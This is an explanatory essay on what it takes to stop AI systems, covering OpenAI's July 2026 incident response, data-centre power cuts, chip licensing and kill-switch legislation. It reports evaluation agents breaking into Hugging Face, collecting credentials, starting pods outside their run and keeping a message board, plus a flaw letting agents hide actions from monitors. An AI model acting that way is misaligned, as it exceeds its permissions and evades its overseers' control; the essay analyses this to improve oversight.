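Knight sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges through an automated router, which split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. The router ran on eight servers. In late July, Knight installed new code for a programme due to start on 1 August, but a technician missed one of the servers. That server still had an unused function from years earlier, and the new code reused a marker in the orders that had once switched that function on.

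When the market opened, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. The eighth ran the old function, which no longer kept count of how much of each order it had filled, so it kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million executed trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. (The SEC's press release describes these as more than 4 million orders, but the settlement order counts executions.) Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

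While the router kept trading, Knight's technicians looked for the cause in the live system. In one attempted fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Returning to the previous version is a sensible first response to many software faults, but here it left the old function on all eight servers while orders with the marker kept arriving. The seven servers then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

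Knight would have done better to disconnect the router from the exchanges, which it could have done without diagnosing the fault. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its staff needed guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market." Knight could automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order.

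Knight had an earlier chance too. From about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading but left Knight with its existing positions. Those were contracts with other people, and Knight could get out of them only by trading at whatever price the market offered.

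### OpenAI's response in July 2026

OpenAI needed several weeks and many separate actions to stop one research model that summer. Some agents running the model in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates and UTC times of its response.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed | What was still running or came back |
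|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Took a compromised internal software service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service | Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board by 8 July |
| 19 July | Began stopping the active evaluation runs | The evaluation could still start again until OpenAI blocked it on 20 July |
| 20 July | Terminated 6 pods, disabled 311 repositories, removed 22 administrator accounts and blocked the evaluation | Other work that used the same family of models |
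| By 23 July | Reported all workloads of the model family shut down and locked its weights | At least one saved version of the model |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference related to the model, and to models derived from it | The same saved version |
| 29 July | Found that version and shut it down | The weights, in restricted storage |

The first stop lasted barely two days. Agents had been using the software service to leave messages for each other, which nobody had intended. The rebuilt service went online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents had set up another message board by 16:01 on 8 July, less than 63 hours later. OpenAI explains that clearing the old board was only a side effect of the rebuild, because the leaders who handled the outage weren't aware of the board or its significance. They had repaired a damaged service, and the models that had damaged it went back to work. (The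 post's own timeline lists the rebuild under 8 July, but the technical report's log has the exact time two days earlier.)

OpenAI had considered stopping the run before that. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the evaluation. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that stopping wasn't necessary.

The alert that led to the real shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37, just over five and a half hours later, and the agents remained active in between. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed what the agents had built for themselves, including the six pods they had started on OpenAI's own cluster. Stopping the evaluation alone might have left these pods running, because they weren't part of it.

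The agents had collected credentials for Hugging Face, and OpenAI found some of them in preserved files on 20 July. OpenAI could delete its copies, but a copied password works until the service that accepts it changes its records, even if the company that found the copy switches off all its computers. OpenAI therefore had to contact Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.

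Even OpenAI needed time to find everything it had to stop. Researchers save a model's weights at many stages of training, and each of these checkpoints can run as a separate model. All workloads of the family were supposedly shut down by 23 July. It isn't clear how much was still running between then and the broader stop on 25 July, which also covered derived models. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The next day it found another checkpoint from the same family still in use. OpenAI describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may be why nobody had noticed it. The ordinary way to find running models is to look for their activity, which can miss copies that people rarely use.

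OpenAI required a separate decision to restart each workload, with conditions on the workload's network access and monitoring. It also removed the checkpoints from their original locations. Together, these measures come fairly close to ensuring that nobody can restart the workloads without new authorization, though OpenAI itself grants that authorization.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

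OpenAI then announced that it is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or evaluation type. Such a tool would have helped the responders on 19 July, who had to identify the runs before they could stop them. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the most specific change, a time limit. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects a problem. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

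On 27 June, responders let the run continue after they traced the alert to the evaluation. Under the new rule, any remaining doubt about a serious alert leads to a pause, much as a broken wire in the lathe's safety circuit stops the machine. But a person still has to make the pause. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end evaluations when the people it pages don't respond, and it ultimately aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

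A pause an hour after detection would have been a large improvement on what happened on 19 July, but too slow for Knight Capital, which lost its money in 45 minutes. OpenAI, which now knows what to look for, claims in hindsight that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, pausing them an hour after the alert would have been soon enough.

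### A pause defined by the ability to act

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Models could presumably still produce text there. OpenAI says it restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewed the workloads one at a time.

In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying it was pausing "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models". The pause covered inference only when a model could use tools, but it is unclear from the wording whether the same limit applied to training and evaluation.

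This is close to safe torque off on the lathe, and it has similar advantages. Researchers can still question a model to find out what went wrong, and the company doesn't have to stop every replica to prevent further harm.

It works best where the company runs the harness, as OpenAI does in its own clusters, because the company can disconnect the model from its tools. A provider could refuse any request from a customer's agent that includes a formal list of tools, but the customer could describe the same tools in ordinary sentences and write a short program to read the replies. A person could also copy a model's command into a terminal by hand. The phrase "defined broadly" may be meant to cover cases like these, and anyone writing a precise definition would have to decide which of them count.

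OpenAI has ended its September pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October. It first tested its defences with teams of agents, fixed the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. An 11-day pause fits the incident date of 20 September given in earlier reports. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, which is probably a mistake.

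OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company now bars internet access during this training. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An agent that did so might never have triggered the alert that starts the 30-minute clock. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

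## Cutting electricity to data centres and chips

Refusing requests, killing processes and revoking credentials all depend on some software continuing to work. Someone could object that cutting the power is the obvious alternative. Every replica, queue and orchestrator needs electricity, so the computation would end without it, no matter what the programs were about to do.

The objection is correct that a power cut, like the lathe's emergency stop, works even if the machine's software is faulty or hostile. If the machines are all in one building and its operator cooperates, cutting the power is probably the surest way to stop them.

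### From the grid to the chip

A large data centre takes electricity from the grid at tens or hundreds of thousands of volts, and transformers reduce this to a few hundred volts. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries typically last five to fifteen minutes. If the grid fails, diesel generators take over, often within about ten seconds. Distribution units divide the supply among rows of racks. Power supplies in each rack or server convert it to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to about one volt.

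| Switch | Who can open it | What happens if only that switch opens |
|---|---|---|
| Grid feed | The electricity company | Batteries carry the load until the generators start |
| Generator connection | The site's engineers | Nothing, as long as the grid is working |
| Output of the battery system | The site's engineers | Equipment on that circuit stops, except servers with a second supply |
| Distribution unit or rack breaker | The site's staff, sometimes a tenant | A row or rack stops, with the same exception |
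| Server power control | Anyone with the right management password | The main processors stop, but a small management controller stays on |
| Regulators beside the chip | Nobody by hand; the server's firmware controls them | The chip slows down or stops |

An electricity company can cut off a whole data centre, but the computers may keep running on backup power. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to their own backup supplies to protect their equipment. This removed roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, which raised the voltage, and the grid's operators had to bring it down. A government that suddenly cut off many data centres could cause the same problem for everyone else on the grid.

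Generators can run for as long as they have fuel. They burn about 270 litres of diesel per megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site with full backup needs about 1.3 million litres to run for 48 hours. Some sites built for AI also have their own gas turbines and may not depend on the grid at all.

To cut the building's power completely, engineers have to disconnect the outputs of the battery systems, and any bypass around them, on both supplies. The chips then stop almost at once, because a server's power supply stores only enough energy to keep it running for perhaps 20 milliseconds. At 3 kilowatts, that is 60 joules, a tiny fraction of what the lathe's spindle stored.

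### The emergency power-off button

Many computer rooms have a button like the one on the press. In the United States, the button comes from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code (NFPA 70). The article is optional, but designers who meet its conditions are allowed more flexible wiring in computer rooms, for instance under a raised floor. The code's newest edition is from 2026, but many states still enforce earlier ones.

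One condition in the 2023 edition is a means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room, or in a marked zone of it. A similar control must disconnect the air conditioning that serves the room and close the fire and smoke dampers. Authorised staff and firefighters must be able to reach the controls in a fire. If the room has its own uninterruptible power supply, the disconnection must also cut the batteries off from their load. Otherwise firefighters could cut the mains and then spray water onto equipment that was still live.

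The button therefore protects people in one room from electric shock, fire and smoke. It doesn't cut power to computers in the next room or in another city, and it works the same way whatever the computers are doing.

Important data centres may lack an emergency power-off button because their owners tend to fear an accidental press more than a slow response to a fire. Article 645 lets "critical operations" sites do without remote controls if they have an approved procedure for removing the power, qualified staff available at all times, smoke detection, and suitable fire suppression and underfloor cabling.

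In January 2005, LiveJournal, a blogging service with more than 100 servers in a Seattle data centre, lost power when another customer there pressed the emergency power-off button by mistake. The electricity came back the same evening, but the service took about a day to recover. Its engineers had to check every database because some disks had reported data as saved when it was still in temporary memory.

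Two years later, a contractor pressed the button on purpose at the company that runs most of California's grid. The grid kept supplying power, but the company lost access to its energy market, and about 20 specialists took roughly seven hours to restore the systems.

### What a power cut erases and what it leaves

A computer's working memory holds data only while it has power. Within seconds of a cut, each GPU loses the copy of the weights in its memory and the cached keys and values. Every running process ends, and unfinished replies are lost. A power cut therefore achieves the second of the six meanings of "stopped", no inference running, at least in that building.

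The weights are still on the disks, and the wholesaler's agent still has power. Cloud queues usually keep copies of each job in several buildings, so the invoices survive too.

A training run loses a little more. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, along with a record of the run's progress, because large clusters often fail. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training the largest of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 GPUs. If the software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a power cut destroys at most half an hour's progress, and the run can continue from the last checkpoint when the electricity returns.

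Distributed AI software may start running again after a power cut without anyone deciding that it should. Operators often set servers to start up when power comes back, and the orchestrator then restores the number of replicas it has on record. By contrast, the European Union's machinery directive requires that a machine not start unexpectedly after a power failure. An engineer who wants a data centre to stay off needs something like the lockout used by maintenance workers, with a padlock on each breaker and the keys held by people who don't run the service.

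Cutting the power would also affect a data centre's other tenants, which is a harder problem. Many data centres rent space to dozens of companies, and a cloud provider may run a hospital's records, a shop's website and a language model in the same hall. A fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon in September 2025 gives some idea of the disruption a shutdown could cause. It took 647 government systems offline. The fire destroyed 96 of them, and staff switched off most of the rest as a precaution. A week later, fewer than a quarter were working again.

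Cutting power at rack breakers reduces this damage if someone knows which racks run the model. It helps that racks of AI chips are often in separate halls. But a provider's login system, network equipment and storage usually serve many products, and someone could easily cut power to one of those by accident.

### One site or many

Cutting power works best on a model that exists in one place. A company training a new model on a single campus can identify the halls it is using, disconnect them and lock the breakers. If nobody has copied a checkpoint elsewhere, the model stops and can't run again until someone removes the locks.

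Vox notes that models in general use, such as Claude and ChatGPT, already run across several data centres. If one ran in 12 buildings in five countries, on three companies' clouds, several operators and perhaps five governments would have to cooperate to cut all its power. They would have to act at roughly the same time, because failover might send all the traffic to any building they missed.

A single replica also uses too little power to stand out. A server with eight high-end AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a replica on 32 chips needs about 41 kilowatts plus cooling. Two British houses with 100-amp main fuses could draw slightly more than that. An electricity company would have little chance of finding one stolen copy of a model from meter readings, although it would easily notice a 100-megawatt training site.

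### The last-resort power proposed in the UK Parliament

British ministers have no general power to order a data centre to shut down. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, complained on 2 June 2026 that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He had proposed a shutdown power as new clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked with him on the clause, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

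The text, Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, had 11 other sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. It would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State a power to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they used or deployed. Three conditions had to hold, on reasonable grounds:

1. Something has compromised an important network or information system.
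2. The use or operation of an AI system has caused or contributed to this.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The clause covered practical arrangements in more detail than most calls for a kill switch. Regulations would have had to require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, give the minister a secure communication channel and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming. This is similar to the press's separate reset. The minister would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days.

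It also had a gap, because an AI system counted as "used or deployed" only if it was available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. The OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face was internal, so if a similar model had attacked British hospitals from a British data centre, the minister might not have been able to use the power.

The House of Commons debated the clause with many others on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the House of Lords without the clause. Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed a revised version there, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Their version closed the gap by covering harm from any AI system operating from data centres. It put duties on AI providers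 as well as data-centre operators, and anyone who broke them could go to prison for up to two years.

The change to cover providers matters because a British minister can have a data centre in Britain shut, but a model may serve British users from Ireland or Virginia. A duty on the provider at least applies to the company that controls the gateways, although enforcing it abroad would be difficult.

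The government opposed the amendment, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. This is a fair warning about dependence, but it answers a broader proposal than the clause, which would have let a minister shut down one system or one building. By 4 September the committee had moved past that part of the bill. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) begins at clause 37 and no longer includes the last-resort powers, which would have followed clause 29. Members don't vote in a Grand Committee, and one objection can block a change, so Clement-Jones and his co-sponsors presumably withdrew the amendment.

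Some supporters doubted that the power to cut off data centres would be enough. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomes the idea but argues that Britain's reliance on foreign providers already gives other countries a kill switch over it. His company would benefit if Britain bought more from domestic providers, but Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, had made a similar point in the June debate, citing the American order on Fable 5 four days earlier.

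The government has since proposed its own powers. Amendments in the September list would let ministers order an essential service, for reasons of national security, to stop using or disable a supplier's product. Under such an order, a water company could disconnect a dangerous model from its pumps without cutting power to the data centre's other customers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment of 19 October is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, calls what seems to be the same clause a very broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

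### Chips that need a licence to run

Instead of finding every building, a government could require the chips themselves to stop unless someone regularly renews their permission to run. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers discussed this kind of control in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, in January 2024. A few months later James Petrie published a design for "offline licensing" that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. A typical scheme works like this:

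1. The chip produces a request with its own identity and a fresh random number.
2. The operator sends the request to the licensor, which might be a regulator or the manufacturer.
3. If the licensor approves, it signs a licence for that chip and that number with a secret key.
4. The operator loads the licence onto the chip. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the operator can carry the file to it.
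5. The chip's firmware checks the signature and the number, so nobody can forge a licence or use an old one twice.
6. The chip counts down the time or the amount of computation the licence allows. When the count reaches zero, it slows to a crawl or stops until it gets a new licence.

This is a lease enforced by hardware. It would stop a stolen copy of a model in an unknown building, as long as the copy ran on licensed chips. It would not stop the wholesaler's agent, which runs on an ordinary processor, or affect the weights stored on a disk. Because the lease applies to chips, a licensor who wants to stop one model has to know which chips run it, or let every licence lapse and stop everything else running on licensed chips too.

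The length of a licence involves the same trade-off as the length of other leases. With 30-day licences and staggered renewals, a chip would run for another 15 days on average after the licensor stopped renewing. One-hour licences would stop chips quickly enough for many emergencies, but ten million chips would need nearly 2,800 renewals a second, and an outage at the licensor lasting more than an hour would stop all of them.

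The chips would also have to resist tampering by their owners. In Petrie's design, the chip must verify its firmware before running it, block the reinstallation of older versions, and store the count securely. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 chip has these features. Petrie warns that the design would still be open to physical attacks, although repeating them on thousands of chips might be expensive. In 2021, researchers in Berlin used such an attack on AMD's server chips, briefly lowering the voltage of the security processor at the right moment to make it run their own code. The owners of the millions of chips already in use could also refuse the firmware update.

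Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, opposes building in a way to disable them. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. His main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It gave the authorities built-in access, and researchers found flaws in it. Reber accepted features like remote wiping on phones because the owner controls them. Nvidia had a commercial reason to be firm, since Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China.

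Aarne, Fist and Withers had already answered part of this. They argue that the mechanism for controlling chips can be public and open to testing, so it doesn't require secret monitoring or an insecure back door. They seem right about secrecy. Licensing also differs from the remote off switch Reber had in mind, because there is no "off" command for an intruder to send. Someone who stole the signing key could only keep chips running that should stop.

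But the proponents' reply doesn't remove the single point of failure. Anyone who can block licence renewals, whether by attacking the licensor's computers or by pressuring its government, can stop every chip that depends on them. Designers could reduce this risk by splitting the signing key among several countries or issuing longer licences, but either change would make a quick emergency stop harder. The reply may do little to reassure customers outside the United States who remember the 19-day suspension of Fable 5.

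### Cutting power or networks worldwide

In the worst case, nobody controls the model or knows where all its copies are. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND Corporation paper, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He looks at three measures a country could in principle take quickly and alone: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and the release of a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) reports his conclusion that none is reliable and that all involve great uncertainty, catastrophic collateral damage and severe practical obstacles.

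The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion is the nearest thing to a worldwide power cut. It induces currents in power lines and electronics everywhere in line of sight of the explosion. An explosion at a height of 100 kilometres would reach everything within a radius of about 1,100 kilometres, so covering every continent would take many explosions. Their effects are hard to predict. An American test in 1962, about 1,450 kilometres from Hawaii, put out some 300 street lights there, but most of the islands' lights stayed on. Hospitals, water pumps and food distribution would depend on the same damaged grid, and a data centre with generators and metal shielding might well keep running after they had failed.

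An internet shutdown would leave the electricity on. 112.ua summarises one method, interfering with the gateway protocols that let separate networks exchange traffic. The many cables and the network's built-in redundancy may make a full disconnection practically impossible. Even a full disconnection would only cut the AI's copies off from each other, and each could keep running wherever it had power and chips. Meanwhile, the people trying to find them would lose their own communications, card payments and much of the world's freight.

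Using another AI avoids most of that damage, but it means releasing a second powerful system during an emergency, and the first system might co-opt it.

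## What laws mean by shutting down an AI system, and whether the machine model can be adapted

Legislators usually specify the result they want, such as a halt or a shutdown, and leave the method to the company. Its engineers then have to work out whether closing the gateways is enough, or whether they must also stop the replicas, cancel the queued jobs and call the cloud partners. Press coverage can make this sound simpler than it is. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill in the US House of Representatives, as requiring that systems can be "immediately powered off", although the bill doesn't mention electricity.

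One example can serve as a test for this bill and two other texts. A developer serves a model from its own data centres and through two cloud companies, which sell access to their own customers. At 11 p.m. the developer learns that it has to shut the model down. At that moment:

- A recruitment agency's software has submitted 60,000 job applications as an overnight batch, and the model has scored 20,000 of them.
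- The wholesaler's agent, running on the wholesaler's computer, has 200 invoices left to pay.
- The developer's researchers are training a new version of the model by reinforcement learning.

By 11:05 the developer has closed its own gateways to new requests. Whether it has now complied depends on which text applies.

### A stop button for the people who use the system

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system be able to interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simpler arrangement may be justified when the risk is small.

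Companies don't have to comply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duty in July 2026. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products like lifts and medical devices. The law firm also reports that the amendment took AI in machinery out of the high-risk regime. If that is right, the requirements for stopping a factory robot will come mainly from the machinery regulation, even if the robot uses AI.

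Annex III includes software that filters job applications, so the agency's system is high-risk. Its maker must supply it in a form that the agency's recruiters can stop. When a recruiter stops it, the software might hide all the scores and return the applications to human staff. This seems a reasonable safe state, because the stopped system rejects no applicants. The maker should design the software to do the same if the model stops responding.

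The model's developer doesn't have to do anything in this case. The model's replicas can score the other 40,000 applications overnight, as long as the software doesn't use the results. The wholesaler's agent probably needs no stop button, because Annex III doesn't list paying invoices.

Of the three texts, this one is closest to the rules for the press. The person with the button works near the hazard, the button stops one system, and the wording describes the state that should result. The recruiter can also check some of that state on her screen, although she may not see a rejection letter already queued in another program.

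But the Act doesn't define a safe state, so each maker has to choose one. A draft European standard may eventually help. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version that the German standards institute DIN published for comment, has clauses on "safe state transition", reaction times, and cases where it isn't technically possible for people to intervene in real time. The comment period ended on 7 October 2026, so the final wording may differ.

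### Whatever the developer controls

California's SB 1047 would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, including unmodified copies and fine-tuned versions. The requirement to stop operation covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

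SB 1047 would have required the developer to cancel the batch as well as close the gateways, because the model is still operating while it scores job applications. The researchers would have had to stop too.

A lawyer could argue either way about who controls the replicas hosted by cloud companies. The developer owns the weights, but the cloud companies own the computers and the gateways. The developer may have only a contractual right to ask them to revoke access, as Anthropic asked AWS to do in June.

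An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have settled the question by including computers that another company provided remotely by agreement. The bill's author narrowed the definition after people who publish open models complained that they couldn't shut down copies that strangers had downloaded. The complaint was fair, but under the new wording a developer's duty shrank whenever it gave up control. The bill partly made up for this by separately requiring companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model. That would work well if the developer rents the computers, but less well if the cloud company runs the model itself and sells access to it.

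The bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor could have checked that the shutdown capability existed, perhaps by watching a drill, but the bill had no procedure for confirming to the state that a particular shutdown had happened.

### Four actions and an audit

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January.

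The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to do four things:

1. Stop inference of their technology.
2. Terminate users' access to it.
3. Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use.
4. Shut the technology down.

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these, or another proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

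An order to terminate users' access might allow the batch to continue, because the agency submitted it before 11 p.m. An order to stop inference would halt the batch, and it would also interrupt the researchers, because reinforcement learning trials are inference too. The bill makes no exception for a company's internal use.

The bill doesn't define "shut down", but it lists the term separately from stopping inference, so a court would probably presume that it means something more. It can't mean deleting the weights, because the company has to preserve them. It could mean, for example, cancelling queued jobs, setting every orchestrator's target to zero, or ending all training. A cautious company might do all of these, while another might only stop inference and report a shutdown. The Secretary could specify the meaning in the detailed rules or in the order itself. The bill also requires the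 department to publish standards for shutting down a system, but they would be voluntary.

The same undefined words affect when the Secretary can act, because interference with "a lawful instruction to shut down" a system is one of the incidents that would justify an order. The wording isn't limited to interference by the AI, so if an orchestrator automatically replaced replicas that an engineer had just killed, someone could argue that it had interfered with a shutdown.

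The bill applies to companies that operate the technology or a system that incorporates it, offer it to third parties, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A large cloud company might qualify and could receive its own order. The Secretary would have to rely on the developer to stop the replicas at a smaller cloud company, and could do so only if the replicas count as the developer's technology.

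The bill also makes an exception for honest mistakes. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a mistake like OpenAI's forgotten checkpoint in July might not be a violation. Without this exception, companies would have less reason to look for forgotten copies, because each one could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day.

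None of the three texts would require anyone to stop the wholesaler's agent. The table shows how each wording applies to the whole example, assuming the order under the AI Kill Switch Act is to "stop inference".

| Still running at 11:05 p.m. | EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e), after the recruiter's stop | SB 1047, full shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act, order to stop inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruitment batch | May continue if the software ignores the scores | Must stop | Must stop |
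| Replicas at the cloud companies | May continue | Unclear | Unclear, unless the cloud company gets its own order |
| The researchers' training run | May continue | Must stop | Must stop |
| The wholesaler's agent, using another model | May continue | May continue | May continue |
| Who can verify the stop | The recruiter, for her own software | An auditor, for the capability only | The Department of Homeland Security |

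It is also unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as addressing that incident in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). But the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and technology that a company doesn't offer to third parties. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Lieu could reply that the attack stopped being a test once the agents entered another company's systems, but the model was still unreleased, so the second exclusion might still apply.

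A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would avoid the second problem. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the act would let the Secretary of Commerce "suspend or restrict" a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Whether the comparison with machines misleads

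Critics of the comparison argue that software has no single point where someone can cut it, and no physical condition that counts as stopped.

Some machines also need power cut at more than one point, and a lathe's designer may have to combine several cuts in one stop function. A software developer could similarly write a single command that closes its gateways, cancels its batches and sets its replicas to zero. But a software designer can't easily change the fact that the parts belong to different organisations. The factory owns everything that moves the lathe, while a complete stop in the example requires action by the developer, two cloud companies, the wholesaler and perhaps the bank. A legislator could give each of them a duty in the shutdown.

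The objection about the stopped state is harder to answer, because friction holds a spindle still but a model stays stopped only as long as someone maintains the access rules and replica targets. The best comparison may therefore be the operational stop, which a machine's controls have to monitor and maintain. A similar rule for AI would require the company to keep checking that the model is stopped until the order ends, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires one confirmation followed by a review.

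Supporters of the bill reply to both points that developers can cut off their own services and should have to keep that ability. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues that "closed-weight" models, whose weights the developer hasn't published, are already breaking into other companies' systems. These are also the models a developer is best able to withdraw. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, notes that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut their models down.

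Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 supports the claim that a developer can shut down its model, but also suggests that a willing company can do so without a new law. OpenAI's response in July is better evidence for a legal obligation, because the company wanted to stop a model and still needed ten days to find the last running copy. A duty to keep an inventory and practise shutdowns might have saved much of that time.

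DW reports two further doubts, that models may one day be able to bypass a kill switch and that the bill would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Engineers can make a bypass less likely by putting the controls on separate computers, with credentials that the model can't reach. Whether a company cooperates depends partly on how large the penalty is relative to its revenue. A penalty of $20 million a day would quickly ruin a company that earns $500 million a year from its technology, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the same penalty would be about 15% of daily revenue. That company might pay it for a few days while it fought the order in court, though openly defying the government would have other consequences.

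### Slowing down and falling back

Other proposals would not begin with a shutdown. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, its developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, disable some features or uses, or withdraw the model. The paper recommends that developers prepare dedicated teams for this and agree with customers beforehand that such measures are allowed. Its proposals don't cover models with published weights, because a developer can't enforce restrictions on those.

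The AI Kill Switch Act adopts their term. The Secretary would have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with measures ranging from throttling a model to shutting it down. One measure is moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

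This approach makes sense for a hospital that uses the model to sort urgent messages from patients. If the model stops running at 11 p.m., the messages pile up unsorted until someone notices. An older model might sort them less well, but the hospital would probably prefer that to nothing. Machine designers keep a lathe's chuck clamped while the spindle slows down for the same reason.

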